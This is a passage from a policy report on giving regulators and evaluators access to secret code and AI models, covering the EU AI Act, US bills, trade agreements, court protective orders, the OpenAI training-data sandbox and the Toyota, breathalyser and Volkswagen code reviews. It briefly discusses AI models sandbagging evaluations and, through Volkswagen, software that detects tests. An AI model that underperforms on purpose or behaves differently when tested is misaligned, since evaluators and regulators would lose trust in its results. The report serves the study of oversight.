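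Nobody can test these provisions soon. Article 74 has applied since 2 August 2026, going by the dates in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed the requirements that an authority would check. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems, including those for biometrics and employment. The remaining systems follow in 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Until the requirements apply, a national authority can hardly show that it needs source code to check compliance with them.

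### The United States: one state law, three bills and a good deal of consent

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out the law, explains that because companies hold most of the expertise, the state lets them design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and has government bodies verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

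California's law does more to build trust than to enable verification. It gives officials reports they can compare and protects employees who speak up, but it does not entitle officials to query an unreleased model or examine its weights. The state's attorney general can still subpoena a company under investigation, just as the CFTC can subpoena a trading firm. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

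At the federal level there were only proposals in early December 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared the three main ones in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how they would do it:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
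- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This is the licensing route, which gives a regulator the firmest hold.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

In the meantime, federal testing depends on voluntary agreements. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements allowing the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to test their models before and after release.

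In September 2026 both companies offered to go further and admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Depending on the terms, these evaluators could get more access than any American statute gives them, or very little. The researchers who investigated at OpenAI's offices, for example, could not query the main model involved.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, has tried to settle the terms beforehand by publishing a letter and a set of *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. The conditions are not binding, but the European Commission's *Call for participants*, issued in November 2026 for a workshop in January 2027, cites them as an example of what experts might propose to the AI Office.

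The Commission still has many open questions about embedded evaluators. It asks whether they should see training data, incident records and models that a company uses only internally, and how long they should stay. It also asks who should settle a dispute about widening the assessment, on what grounds a company may redact or delay a report, and whether evaluators should be free to publish what access the company refused them. That freedom would help with voluntary arrangements in particular, because readers of a favourable report could then see what the evaluators had not been able to check.

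Article 92 might eventually make such visits mandatory. The Commission's regulation already allows employee-level access and sets no maximum duration for it. Uuk criticised the draft for having no minimum duration and no duty to publish findings, and the final version still has neither. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

### The industry's objections

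Google objected to source code access in 2021, arguing that auditing inputs and outputs would work better. The simulated audits by Goyal and colleagues showed that it does for some questions. But it works poorly when a model may be underperforming on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. Uuk cites the evaluation group METR, which tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025 and warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". METR also said it lacked information it needed to interpret its results. It found no proof of sandbagging but could not rule it out with the access it had.

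AI companies can also make the trading firms' complaint about leaks, and they have a stronger case. Whoever steals a model's weights can run the model and use further training to remove its safeguards, so a leak from a regulator could endanger the public as well as the company's profits. To prevent leaks, the EU binds evaluators to secrecy and checks their security. It could protect the weights better by having evaluators work on the provider's own machines, so that the weights stay there. The regulation permits this but does not require it. The CFTC's draft rule similarly did not specify where inspectors should read trading code.

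Another complaint is that governments use inspection as a pretext to take technology from foreign firms. Software companies have won some protection against this in trade agreements.

### Trade agreements that protect source code

The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, which took effect in 2018, prohibits its members from demanding source code as a condition for importing, selling or using another member's software. The ban covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. The 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada dropped those limits and extended the protection to algorithms "expressed in" source code. It also added an exception that allows regulators and courts to require a company to preserve its code and hand it over for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action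 or court case, subject to safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

The ban in the agreement between the EU and the United Kingdom does not depend on market entry. Its exceptions cover courts, competition authorities and regulators that protect users' safety online, and more general exceptions can apply to certification.

Supporters of these clauses say the exceptions leave regulators all the room they need, and for investigations after an accident they seem to be right. An agency that asks one company for the code behind one incident easily fits the North American exception. That exception even lets the agency require the company to preserve the code, a power the CFTC failed to obtain.

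Routine inspection is harder to reconcile with these clauses. If a government examined the code of every advanced model before release, access would become a condition of sale, which the clauses prohibit, and a company could argue that a standing requirement is not a "specific" examination. A government could invoke a treaty's general exceptions, but it would usually have to show that its measure was necessary, and the company's home government could reply that testing outputs would have been enough. The exceptions also name public bodies, so an independent researcher or a private laboratory would probably have to act on a regulator's behalf. Irion (2022) warned in *Algorithms Off-limits?* that accountability for algorithms would suffer if trade law restricted access to code.

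The United States, long the main promoter of such clauses, came to share some of these doubts. In October 2023 it withdrew its support for a source code clause in the e-commerce talks at the World Trade Organization, saying it wanted room for its own debate on regulation. The 2024 text from those talks contains no such clause.

None of the three agreements mentions weights. In the North American one, an algorithm is a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem or obtaining a result. That definition fits a training program much better than it fits weights, which are a file of learned numbers. Read literally, the clauses may protect the few hundred or few thousand lines of code that train a model but not the model itself. Companies would no doubt argue for a broader reading, since competitors would want the weights most.

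## Protecting trade secrets during a review: the rules courts use

Companies that sue each other in American courts often have to let the other side read their source code. A firm that accuses a rival of infringing a patent may need the rival's code to prove it, and can request the code during discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand relevant evidence from the other. The rival cannot refuse just because the code is secret, but it can ask the court for a protective order. Under such an order, the firm's outside lawyers and hired experts may read the code, but its own engineers and managers may not.

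The US District Court for the Northern District of California, which covers San Francisco and Silicon Valley, has a well-known template called the *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents, Highly Sensitive Confidential Information*. A guide for judges from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, uses the template to show how courts sort secrets into three levels: confidential material, highly confidential material for "attorneys' eyes only", and source code. Many of the template's clauses are optional, and the parties can change them.

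### Who may read the code

Suppose a small mapping company claims that a larger rival's navigation app infringes its patent on route planning, and it wants an expert to read the app's code. The expert must never have worked for either company or any of their competitors, and must not expect to. This rule stops the expert from taking the rival's methods to a competitor's engineers, but it also excludes many of the people who know route planning best, because they learned it in the industry. The small company's in-house lawyers are not allowed to see the code at all.

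The small company must name its expert before the review starts. It sends the rival the expert's CV and home city, along with a list of everyone who has paid the expert for work in the field and every case in which the expert has testified over the past five years. The rival has 14 days to object in writing. If the two sides can't settle the objection, the small company must ask the judge for permission, but the rival must prove that the risk of harm outweighs the need for this expert. The procedure can expose a consultant who also advises a competitor. It delays the review by at least two weeks if the rival uses its full time, and the rival learns who the experts are and broadly what they want to see.

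Because reviewers may remember the code they read, an optional clause bars anyone who has seen it from helping to write or amend patents in the same field until two years after the case ends. They may still help someone challenge a patent. Without this bar, a lawyer could read a rival's code, draft a patent claim that covers it, and give the client grounds for another lawsuit. Patent lawyers and inventors who agree to review code under this clause give up part of their income, so some may turn the work down.

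### The room and the printer

The rival puts the code on a secured computer with no connection to the internet or to other machines. The computer is kept in a secured room, normally at the office of the rival's lawyers, and the expert can use it during business hours. The expert may not copy any code to a device. These rules prevent bulk copying and protect the code from hackers who break into the expert's own computer. However, the expert has to travel, work short days and manage without looking up unfamiliar software online.

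The rival must provide the code in a form that the expert can reasonably read and search. The model order does not require the rival to install analysis tools, or the compiler and other tools needed to build the program, so the parties have to negotiate over tools separately. Without build tools, the expert can read the program but cannot run it, and may not notice a missing file that trying to build the program would often reveal. Experts who reviewed Toyota's engine software under a protective order also had to work in a closed room.

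The rival may watch the expert, but only to make sure nobody copies or records code. An observer can stop someone from photographing the screen, but can also notice which files the expert keeps open. The CFTC's chairman feared that trading firms would do this if they hosted his inspectors. The expert may take notes, but any extract or summary of the code counts as protected material, so the expert must store the notes securely and show them only to people the order allows to see the code.

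The expert may request paper copies of limited portions of the code needed for a court filing, an expert report, a deposition (questioning under oath before trial) or the trial, but not merely to read the code elsewhere. The model order sets no maximum number of pages, though parties often agree on one. If the rival thinks a request is too large, the small company must take the dispute to the judge within three weeks and justify the pages. This prevents the expert from carrying out a whole program in small pieces. The expert must lock up the printouts and may not scan them, so they can only be searched by hand. The rival makes the printouts, so it learns which parts of the code the expert considers important.

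### After the review

Readers may use what they learn only for that lawsuit. This protects the owner's secrets from use in a competing product or an unrelated claim. It also means that an expert who finds a safety fault unrelated to the case needs permission from the owner or the court to report it to a regulator. A public authority that copied this clause unchanged would defeat much of the purpose of its inspection.

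Within 60 days after the case ends, each side must return or destroy the other's material and certify in writing that it has done so. Lawyers may keep their filings, the expert reports and their own working papers, under the same duty of secrecy. The rule reduces the number of forgotten copies, but anyone who later doubts the expert's findings must obtain access again.

Every expert signs an undertaking and accepts that the court can punish a breach as contempt. Someone who discloses material by accident must tell the owner immediately and try to get it back. The best-known breach occurred in *Apple v. Samsung*, a patent case in the same court. Samsung's law firm failed to black out all the secret terms of Apple's licences in an expert's report, which then reached Samsung employees. In 2014 a judge ordered the firm to pay Apple and Nokia about $2 million in legal costs. The terms were commercial,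 but an expert report on source code could leak in the same way, however secure the review room.

### Inspecting OpenAI's training data

Authors and publishers who accuse AI companies of copying their works have since used the same kind of room to inspect the companies' training data. In autumn 2024, a group of authors including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates agreed with OpenAI on an inspection. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that they would work in a secure room, at a computer with no access to the internet or any other network. The room was at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, and Futurism described the agreement as the first time OpenAI had let outsiders view this data.

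The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news publishers followed. The parties adapted the usual secrecy rules for newspapers. Under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Regarding Protective Order* (2025), a party could name up to five in-house lawyers to read the other side's highly confidential documents, provided their roles would not allow them to use the documents for competitive or editorial decisions. A separate order covered source code, and reviewers could see ChatGPT's code only in a secure room disconnected from the internet, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025).

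Experts can read the important parts of a program, but a large language model's training data is too large to read in full, so the publishers had to search it. OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools to search the data efficiently. It proposed a "sandbox", a room in San Francisco with laptops on which the publishers could run searches themselves, and the judge agreed. The most detailed account of what followed is the publishers' own, in a later motion asking the court to penalise OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They counted nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They complained that OpenAI had refused to install some of the software they had sent in advance and had shut down searches that were still running.

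On 14 November 2024 OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the two virtual machines set aside for the inspection. Dataconomy reported that the publishers' teams had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month. The engineers recovered most of the data but not the folder structure or file names, so the publishers could no longer use it to trace where their articles appeared in the training data. The publishers had "no reason to believe" the erasure was intentional, according to the letter quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*. OpenAI disputed their account. Mealey's *OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined News Plaintiffs AI Search Results* (2024) describes an argument over whether OpenAI had deleted the material or only reformatted it, so that the publishers could run their searches again.

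Either way, the publishers had to redo work because the owner of the data also controlled the machines that held their results. A ban on copying makes such accidents worse, since reviewers cannot keep a backup elsewhere. An order could require the owner to keep encrypted backups of the reviewers' work and to warn them before changing the machines.

The publishers spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run on their behalf. They say they learned only later that OpenAI had already searched for their content in an internal project called Giraffe. If so, many of their flights across the country were unnecessary.

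### The dispute over ChatGPT logs

The publishers also wanted records of users' conversations, which could show how often ChatGPT repeated their articles. For these records, the privacy of users who had no part in the lawsuit mattered more than OpenAI's trade secrets. In May 2025 the judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. An agreement in October gave OpenAI a way out of that open-ended duty, and Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) recommends the agreement as an example to other companies.

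The publishers and OpenAI argued for months about how many conversations to examine. The publishers asked for 120 million and accepted 20 million as a first step, with identifying details removed. OpenAI then resisted handing over the whole sample, calling the handover "one of the largest transfers of private personal information" ever ordered by a US district court (OpenAI, 2025). It wanted to run search terms itself and give the publishers only the relevant chats. *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* reports that Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objections in January 2026.

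By then OpenAI had delivered the sample with more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per conversation, most of them made by an AI tool. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who oversees discovery in the case, called the data unusable, and OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions later that January. In March Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

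In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting billions of conversations and hiding its ability to search both the training data and the logs. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to make it pay their legal and expert fees, including the cost of the sandbox. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and that it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on discovery, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). There was no public sign of a ruling by early December.

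The publishers' motion is one side's account, and the public version hides much of the testimony it relies on. But the dispute exposes a gap in the rules on review rooms, which control what the reviewer can take away but do little to establish whether the owner has described its own systems accurately. The judge set up the sandbox because OpenAI had told her that searching would be slow for everyone. An AI auditor similarly has to rely on a developer's account of what records it keeps or how its models can be tested.

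### What changes when the secret is an AI model

The rules about who may see trade secrets carry over to AI audits fairly easily. A developer can check an evaluator's past clients, as a software company checks an expert's, and the European Commission already requires that outsiders who read its case files be named in advance. A temporary ban on working for competing AI companies could replace the ban on patent work, although it would shrink an already small pool of evaluators.

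The rules about the room where reviewers inspect the software need more change for AI audits, because model weights are worth more to a thief than most source code. *Position* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models in the tens of millions of dollars.

Weights also leak differently from code. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 200 gigabytes, which would take more than 100 million pages to print. No evaluator will carry that out on paper, so limits on printed pages do nothing to protect weights. A limit on how much data can leave the machine protects them much better. But an evaluator could write a model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and their sizes, on a single sheet, so rules on notes and on later employment still matter for secrets of that kind.

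The evaluator must also run the model, and a large commercial model cannot run on an offline laptop. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor needs at least black-box access to get concrete evidence about the specific system being audited, and that such limited access can ease worries about trade secrets. Evaluators who need more can work in a secure room at the developer's premises, or remotely through an interface that runs their tools on the model and returns the results. Casper and colleagues point out that the weights can stay on the developer's servers in both cases.

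An evaluator can learn trade secrets without receiving a copy of the model's weights. Bucknall and colleagues note that an evaluator who sees the probability of each possible next word can work out some details of the model's architecture.

In all these arrangements, the evaluator works on someone else's machines, as the publishers did in the sandbox. The publishers could complain to a judge, but an evaluator who is there by the company's consent can complain only to the company. Casper and colleagues also doubt that, without outside legal structures, companies could enforce security rules as firmly on auditors as on employees. Judges can enforce such rules on experts by holding violators in contempt of court. A law on AI audits could similarly penalize evaluators who leak confidential information, and developers who obstruct evaluators.

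### Keeping the evaluator's tests secret as well

Protective orders mainly protect the owner's secrets, but reviewers have secrets too. American law protects much of the work that lawyers and their experts do to prepare a case. Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026) describes a case in which a group of authors tested ChatGPT by asking it to summarise their books. OpenAI demanded all their prompts, including those that had not helped their case, but the court sided with the authors. In March 2026 OpenAI similarly demanded that the Times hand over the prompts behind an exhibit in its complaint, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

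An evaluator outside a lawsuit has no such protection unless a contract or a statute provides it. Bucknall and colleagues call the resulting conflict the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Let P(owner) be the information that the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R(evaluator) the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. Define P(evaluator) and R(owner) in the same way. A mutual privacy problem exists when both pairs overlap:

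P(owner) ∩ R(evaluator) ≠ ∅ and P(evaluator) ∩ R(owner) ≠ ∅

Suppose an evaluator has 300 secret questions that test whether a model can help attack a power grid. To interpret the answers, the evaluator wants to see the model's internal activity and know how the developer trained it, which the developer would prefer not to reveal. The developer wants proof that the evaluator is not copying the weights or running tests outside the agreed set. The easiest proof is a recording of everything the evaluator does, but the recording will contain the questions. The developer could then train its next model on them, and a high score would no longer mean much. If the questions leaked further, they might help an attacker.

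When the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model, they used only a "semi-private" set of puzzles and kept their fully private set off the company's servers. Some developers offer not to store what customers send, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. The European Commission can require a provider to switch off its logs, but the same doubt applies.

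Technical solutions are at an early stage. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data, for example that a particular set of weights earned a particular score on a test. The versions that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed hide the model from the evaluator but assume the owner sees the whole audit. They knew of no method for proving that a company is not logging an evaluator's questions.

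A secure enclave comes closer to protecting both sides. It is a sealed area of a chip that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The developer loads the weights, the evaluator loads the questions, and only an agreed result, such as a score, comes out. Trask and colleagues built a prototype in 2024, but it could run only standard sets of questions, and the evaluator had to know the model's architecture. An investigator who chooses each test based on the last answer, as a good code reviewer does, would need something more flexible.

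Evaluators have reasons to let the developer see the tests. Nobody outside can judge the quality of a secret test, and a developer who knows the plan can help. After METR audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could instead give evaluators more information about the model, and that an accreditation body could check the quality of their work. Their reply is convincing for tests that evaluators want to reuse. For one-off tests, openness does less harm, and the developer could see them as soon as the evaluation is over.

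Bucknall and colleagues also suggest using a neutral intermediary who sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. American judges can already appoint neutral experts. In the Times case, a neutral engineer with access to OpenAI's systems could have checked in September 2024, before anyone built a sandbox, whether the company could search its own training data.

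## Giving reviewers enough time and material: Toyota's engine software and breath testers

Reviewers who inspect code in a secure room may still not receive all of it or have enough time to understand it. Two teams examined the engine software of the 2005 Toyota Camry between 2010 and 2013. NASA, the US space agency, found no software fault that explained why some Toyotas had reportedly sped up on their own. Engineers working for people suing Toyota then spent far longer with the code and described several such faults.

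### NASA's four months with the code

In older Camrys, a mechanical linkage connected the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that controls engine power by letting in air. From the 2002 model on, Toyota used sensors, a motor and a computer instead. By 2010 it had recalled nearly eight million vehicles in the United States for accelerator pedals that stuck or caught on floor mats, and members of Congress wanted to know whether the electronics could also cause unintended acceleration.

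The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, asked NASA for help. According to NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011), the team had to find out whether the throttle system had weaknesses that could cause unintended acceleration, and whether these could realistically occur in everyday driving. The team list has 33 engineers and scientists, only some of whom worked on software.

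The software appendix, NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, describes how the reviewers worked. From mid-April to mid-August 2010, they read the code in offices Toyota controlled, on computers Toyota supplied, and agreed not to take any of the code away. The comments in the code were in Japanese. Toyota flew in specialists from Japan and answered more than 100 formal requests.

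The program had more than 280,000 lines. NASA ran several static analysis tools on it, because each tool tends to find different errors. One of them, Coverity, produced 418 warnings, none of which led to a cause of unintended acceleration. NASA also built simplified models of parts of the program and used a tool called Spin to check every possible sequence of events in them. The team tested its ideas on bench simulators and on six cars whose owners had complained.

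NASA identified two ways the electronics might open the throttle wide without recording a fault code. One required two precisely matched electrical faults in the pedal sensors. The other required a software malfunction in the main processor, and the team found no path in the code that would cause such a malfunction. NASA concluded that it had found no software defects that "unilaterally" cause unintended acceleration, but warned that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system".

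The appendix also lists unfinished work. The team didn't start building a version of the whole program for automated testing until mid-July, so it had only intermediate results. It had not analysed every use of recursion in the program, where a function calls itself directly or through other functions. NASA also wanted more tests of how the car behaves when its processor restarts.

The government left out these cautions when it announced the results in February 2011. In the US Department of Transportation's *U.S. Department Of Transportation Releases Results From NHTSA-NASA Study Of Unintended Acceleration*, Secretary Ray LaHood said, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy critical of Toyota, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult to work out how it and NASA had reached their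 conclusions.

### A longer review for the plaintiffs

People suing Toyota over crashes and financial losses obtained the code through the courts. They hired Michael Barr, an engineer who specialises in embedded software, which runs inside devices. Barr (2013) recounts in *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* that he led seven engineers from January 2012 in a secure room in Maryland. The team started from NASA's work and went on to parts that NASA had lacked the time or files to examine.

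| | NASA | Barr's team |
|---|---|---|
| Working for | The road safety regulator | People suing Toyota |
| Time with the code | About 4 months | About 18 months |
| Vehicles covered by the code review | Mainly the four-cylinder 2005 Camry | Several Toyota and Lexus models from about 2002 to 2010 |
| Inner workings of the operating system | Not reviewed | Reviewed |
| Code of the second chip, which monitors the main processor | Not supplied | Reviewed |
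| Conclusion on software | No defect found that causes unintended acceleration by itself | Defects that can cause it |

NASA wrote that it had "unrestricted access" to the source code, but that access did not include the monitor chip's program. Toyota did not have a copy either, because its supplier Denso had written it. So a company can hand over everything it has, and reviewers can still lack code that matters for safety.

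### How a stopped task could hold the throttle open

The engine software consists of 24 tasks, small programs that take turns on the main processor. The operating system keeps a record in memory of which tasks should run. In his slides for the trial, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, Barr explained that changing a single bit of this record could stop a task from ever running again, which engineers call task death.

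The most important task was called Task X in court to keep its real name secret. It turned the position of the pedal into a command for the throttle. If it stopped running, the pedal stopped working, but another task kept driving the throttle motor according to the last command, which could leave the driver with an open throttle.

Barr's team found several errors that could corrupt memory in this way. One concerned the stack, the area of memory where a program keeps temporary data. If the data outgrows the stack, it overwrites the memory next to it. Toyota had told NASA that the program never used more than 41% of the stack. Barr calculated 94%, before allowing for recursion. Toyota's figure was lower because it left out about 350 functions and some of the operating system's own use. The safety margin was therefore thin, but Barr's calculation doesn't show that the stack ever overflowed in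 a customer's car.

Toyota had built in protections, but Barr described gaps in each of them:

- The program kept a second copy of many important values so that it could notice corruption. It kept no second copy of the operating system's record of tasks or of the throttle command.
- Most of the main processor's fail-safes, such as limiting engine speed when the driver releases the pedal, were part of Task X and stopped with it.
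- A watchdog timer was supposed to restart the processor if the software stopped working properly, but it could not detect the death of most tasks.
- The monitor chip could cut the engine's power after Task X died, but only once the driver pressed or released the brake.

NASA had also believed that the memory hardware corrected single-bit errors, and its report lists this correction among the car's defences against corrupted data. The 2005 Camry had no such hardware, and Barr testified that Toyota had told NASA in an email that it did, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013).

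That mistake helps to explain why the two reviews reached different results. NASA selected errors for vehicle tests only if they could last long enough to match drivers' accounts, and it noted that the program refreshed most sensor and control data at least every 16 milliseconds. A corrupted throttle command would normally be replaced almost at once, but it stays if the task that refreshes it has stopped running. NASA considered memory corruption but reported that it could not demonstrate it. NASA's conclusion about defects that act "unilaterally" and Barr's conclusion could both be true, because Barr's explanation requires a corrupted bit and fail-safes that miss the result.

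### What the tests showed and what the experts inferred

The plaintiffs' experts stopped tasks in real Camrys. For 15 of the 24 tasks, the car failed to detect that the task had stopped in at least one test. In one test of Task X, a car with its cruise control set to 68 mph accelerated past 90 mph, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds. In another, the driver was braking lightly when the task stopped, and the throttle stayed open until he took his foot completely off the brake, which few drivers would think to do in an emergency.

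These tests show what a Camry can do once Task X has died, but not how often that happens on the road, since the experts caused the failures themselves. Barr pointed out that restarting the car erases the evidence of such a failure. NASA found no general rise in complaints when Toyota introduced the electronic throttle, although complaints did rise after publicity. This counts against software as a common cause of unintended acceleration, but reports were so rare, at about one per 100,000 vehicles a year, that software could easily have caused an occasional case without noticeably changing the figures.

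The Oklahoma case *Bookout v. Toyota* concerned a crash in September 2007. Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in her 2005 Camry when she found she couldn't stop it. She pulled the parking brake, which left a skid mark 150 feet long, but the car hit an embankment. She was badly injured, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died.

Nobody recovered a record of a dead task from Bookout's car, so Barr relied on other evidence: inspectors had found no mechanical fault, photographs showed no trapped pedal, and the car should have stopped sooner if the throttle had been closed. He judged it more likely than not that Task X had died, but acknowledged that he could not identify the specific defect with certainty. The plaintiffs' lawyer told Safety Research & Strategies that the verdict rested partly on the skid marks, because they showed that Bookout was braking. The skid marks are weaker evidence of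 a software fault, since a driver pressing the accelerator by mistake might also have pulled the parking brake.

Toyota blamed driver error. In a related federal case over another 2005 Camry, it argued that proper use of the brake would always close a stuck throttle, so a dead task could not cause unintended acceleration. Barr replied that this failed if the driver was already braking when the task died. The judge noted the disagreement but did not resolve it.

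The Oklahoma jury sided with the plaintiffs in October 2013, awarded $3 million in total and found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard". Toyota settled before the jury could add punitive damages. *Toyota Case* (Yoshida, 2013) reports that this was the first such case in which a jury heard extensive testimony from embedded-software experts. The jury found Toyota liable by the civil standard of proof, which requires much less certainty than an engineer would want before naming the cause of a crash.

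Even 16 months were not enough to find everything. In May 2013, a month after the deadline for initial expert reports in the federal case, Barr's team found another bug. By his account, it could open the throttle to 84 degrees even when no software task had stopped running. In *St. John v. Toyota Motor Sales, U.S.A., Inc* (2013), the US District Court for the Central District of California excluded Barr's report on the bug because it was late, without deciding whether he was right. A court needs deadlines to be fair to both sides, but a safety regulator would have good reason to examine a fault found a month late.

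The same judge later acknowledged that no single expert had shown that an identified defect caused the crash in that case. He still let the design-defect claim go forward, because the law did not require the plaintiff to name the exact defect (Selna, 2013, *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices*).

### New Jersey's breath testers

*State v. Chun*, which the New Jersey Supreme Court decided in 2008, raised a narrower question about software. The state's police measured the alcohol in drivers' breath with the Alcotest 7110, made by Draeger. Twenty people charged with drunk driving argued that they could not challenge its readings without knowing how it calculated them. Draeger was not originally a party and resisted giving up the code, but it later joined the case. In 2007 the court sent the case back to a retired judge so that experts could examine the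 software.

Base One, a software firm working for the defendants, reported that a checking tool had produced about three warnings for every five lines of code. It also criticised the program for giving later readings more weight when averaging a series, and found that the programmers had switched off a check for invalid processor instructions. It concluded that the code fell short of industry standards. SysTest Labs, working for Draeger, concluded that the program would produce reliable results.

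The review found one error that could change a result. The device normally takes two breath samples, and takes a third if the first two differ too much. In tests with a third sample, the program could write data beyond the memory set aside for it and report a wrong figure.

The court allowed the state to keep using the Alcotest because the issue was whether its readings were reliable, and untidy code can still calculate correctly. It ordered the state to correct the error and, until then, to recalculate three-sample results with a set formula. It also required recalibration every six months and a smaller minimum breath sample for women over 60. In 2013 defendants returned to the court to complain that the state had not installed corrected software.

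A problem outside the code did more damage. In *State v. Cassidy* (2018), the same court ruled more than 20,000 Alcotest results inadmissible because a police sergeant was accused of skipping a required temperature check when calibrating the devices.

The breath tester case also shows that a count of warnings is a poor measure of danger. In the Toyota reviews, NASA checked 35 of the car industry's MISRA coding rules and counted 7,134 violations, while Barr checked the full set and counted 81,514. Most of the difference probably comes from the number of rules checked. Reviewers have to trace a violation's effect on a breath reading or a throttle to learn whether it matters.

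### How to read a report that found no fault

How much a regulator learns from a review that finds no fault depends on how likely the review was to find one if it existed. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a program contains a dangerous fault. If a review with an 80% chance of catching the fault finds nothing, the chance that it exists falls to about 17%. If the review had only a 20% chance of catching it, that figure falls only to about 44%.

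Nobody can calculate these chances exactly for a real program. Reviewers can get a rough idea by planting known faults in a copy and seeing how many a second team finds, although real faults may be harder to spot. Readers can also make a rough judgment themselves if the report gives them:

- the exact question, including what counts as a fault and whether it must cause harm by itself
- the product versions and components examined, and any that the owner did not supply
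- the reviewers' skills, who paid them, and how long they had with the code
- the methods used, what those methods cannot detect, and how many warnings the reviewers followed up
- which facts the reviewers checked themselves and which they took from the owner
- the work they left unfinished, and whether the product keeps records that would reveal a fault in use
- how much of the evidence the owner or the authority removed from the public version.

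NASA reported much of this, including the work it had not finished, but it stated as fact that the memory had error correction, without saying that it was relying on Toyota's word. AI evaluators should mark the claims they were told but did not verify. The summary also has to include the evaluation's main limits, since LaHood's one sentence reached far more people than NASA's appendix.

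## Combining code review with tests the product cannot recognise: Volkswagen

The engineers who examined Toyota's code were looking for mistakes, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had deliberately hidden a function in the software of its diesel cars. The function detected official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls properly only while a test seemed to be under way. American regulators certified these cars for years. Measurements on ordinary roads exposed the fraud, and regulators got Volkswagen to explain it by threatening to withhold certification. Outside researchers published their analyses of the code only after Volkswagen had confessed.

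### What Volkswagen had to disclose

A manufacturer cannot sell a car in the United States without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). California's Air Resources Board (CARB) issues its own certificates. According to Volkswagen's 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, an application had to include the results of the standard tests, a description of the engine and its emission controls, and a detailed description of every "auxiliary emission control device", with a justification for each.

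That term covers any part of the design that senses something, such as temperature or speed, and uses it to switch, delay or adjust the emission controls. Many such devices are legal, such as one that briefly turns the controls down to protect the engine from damage. A device is an illegal defeat device if it weakens the controls in normal driving and no exception applies. The exceptions include protecting the vehicle and starting the engine.

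The disclosure rule therefore already covered what Volkswagen was doing. But the manufacturer wrote the list of devices, and the agencies tested the car from the outside, by measuring its exhaust in a laboratory. The car follows a published pattern of speeds on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that let the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The main American test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 km. Because the pattern is published, anyone can repeat the test, but a dishonest programmer also knows exactly what the car's software should look for.

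Volkswagen's staff met both agencies and explained the emission controls in detail, but left out the function that recognised tests. The agencies had no independent way to check whether the explanation was complete.

### The measurements on the road

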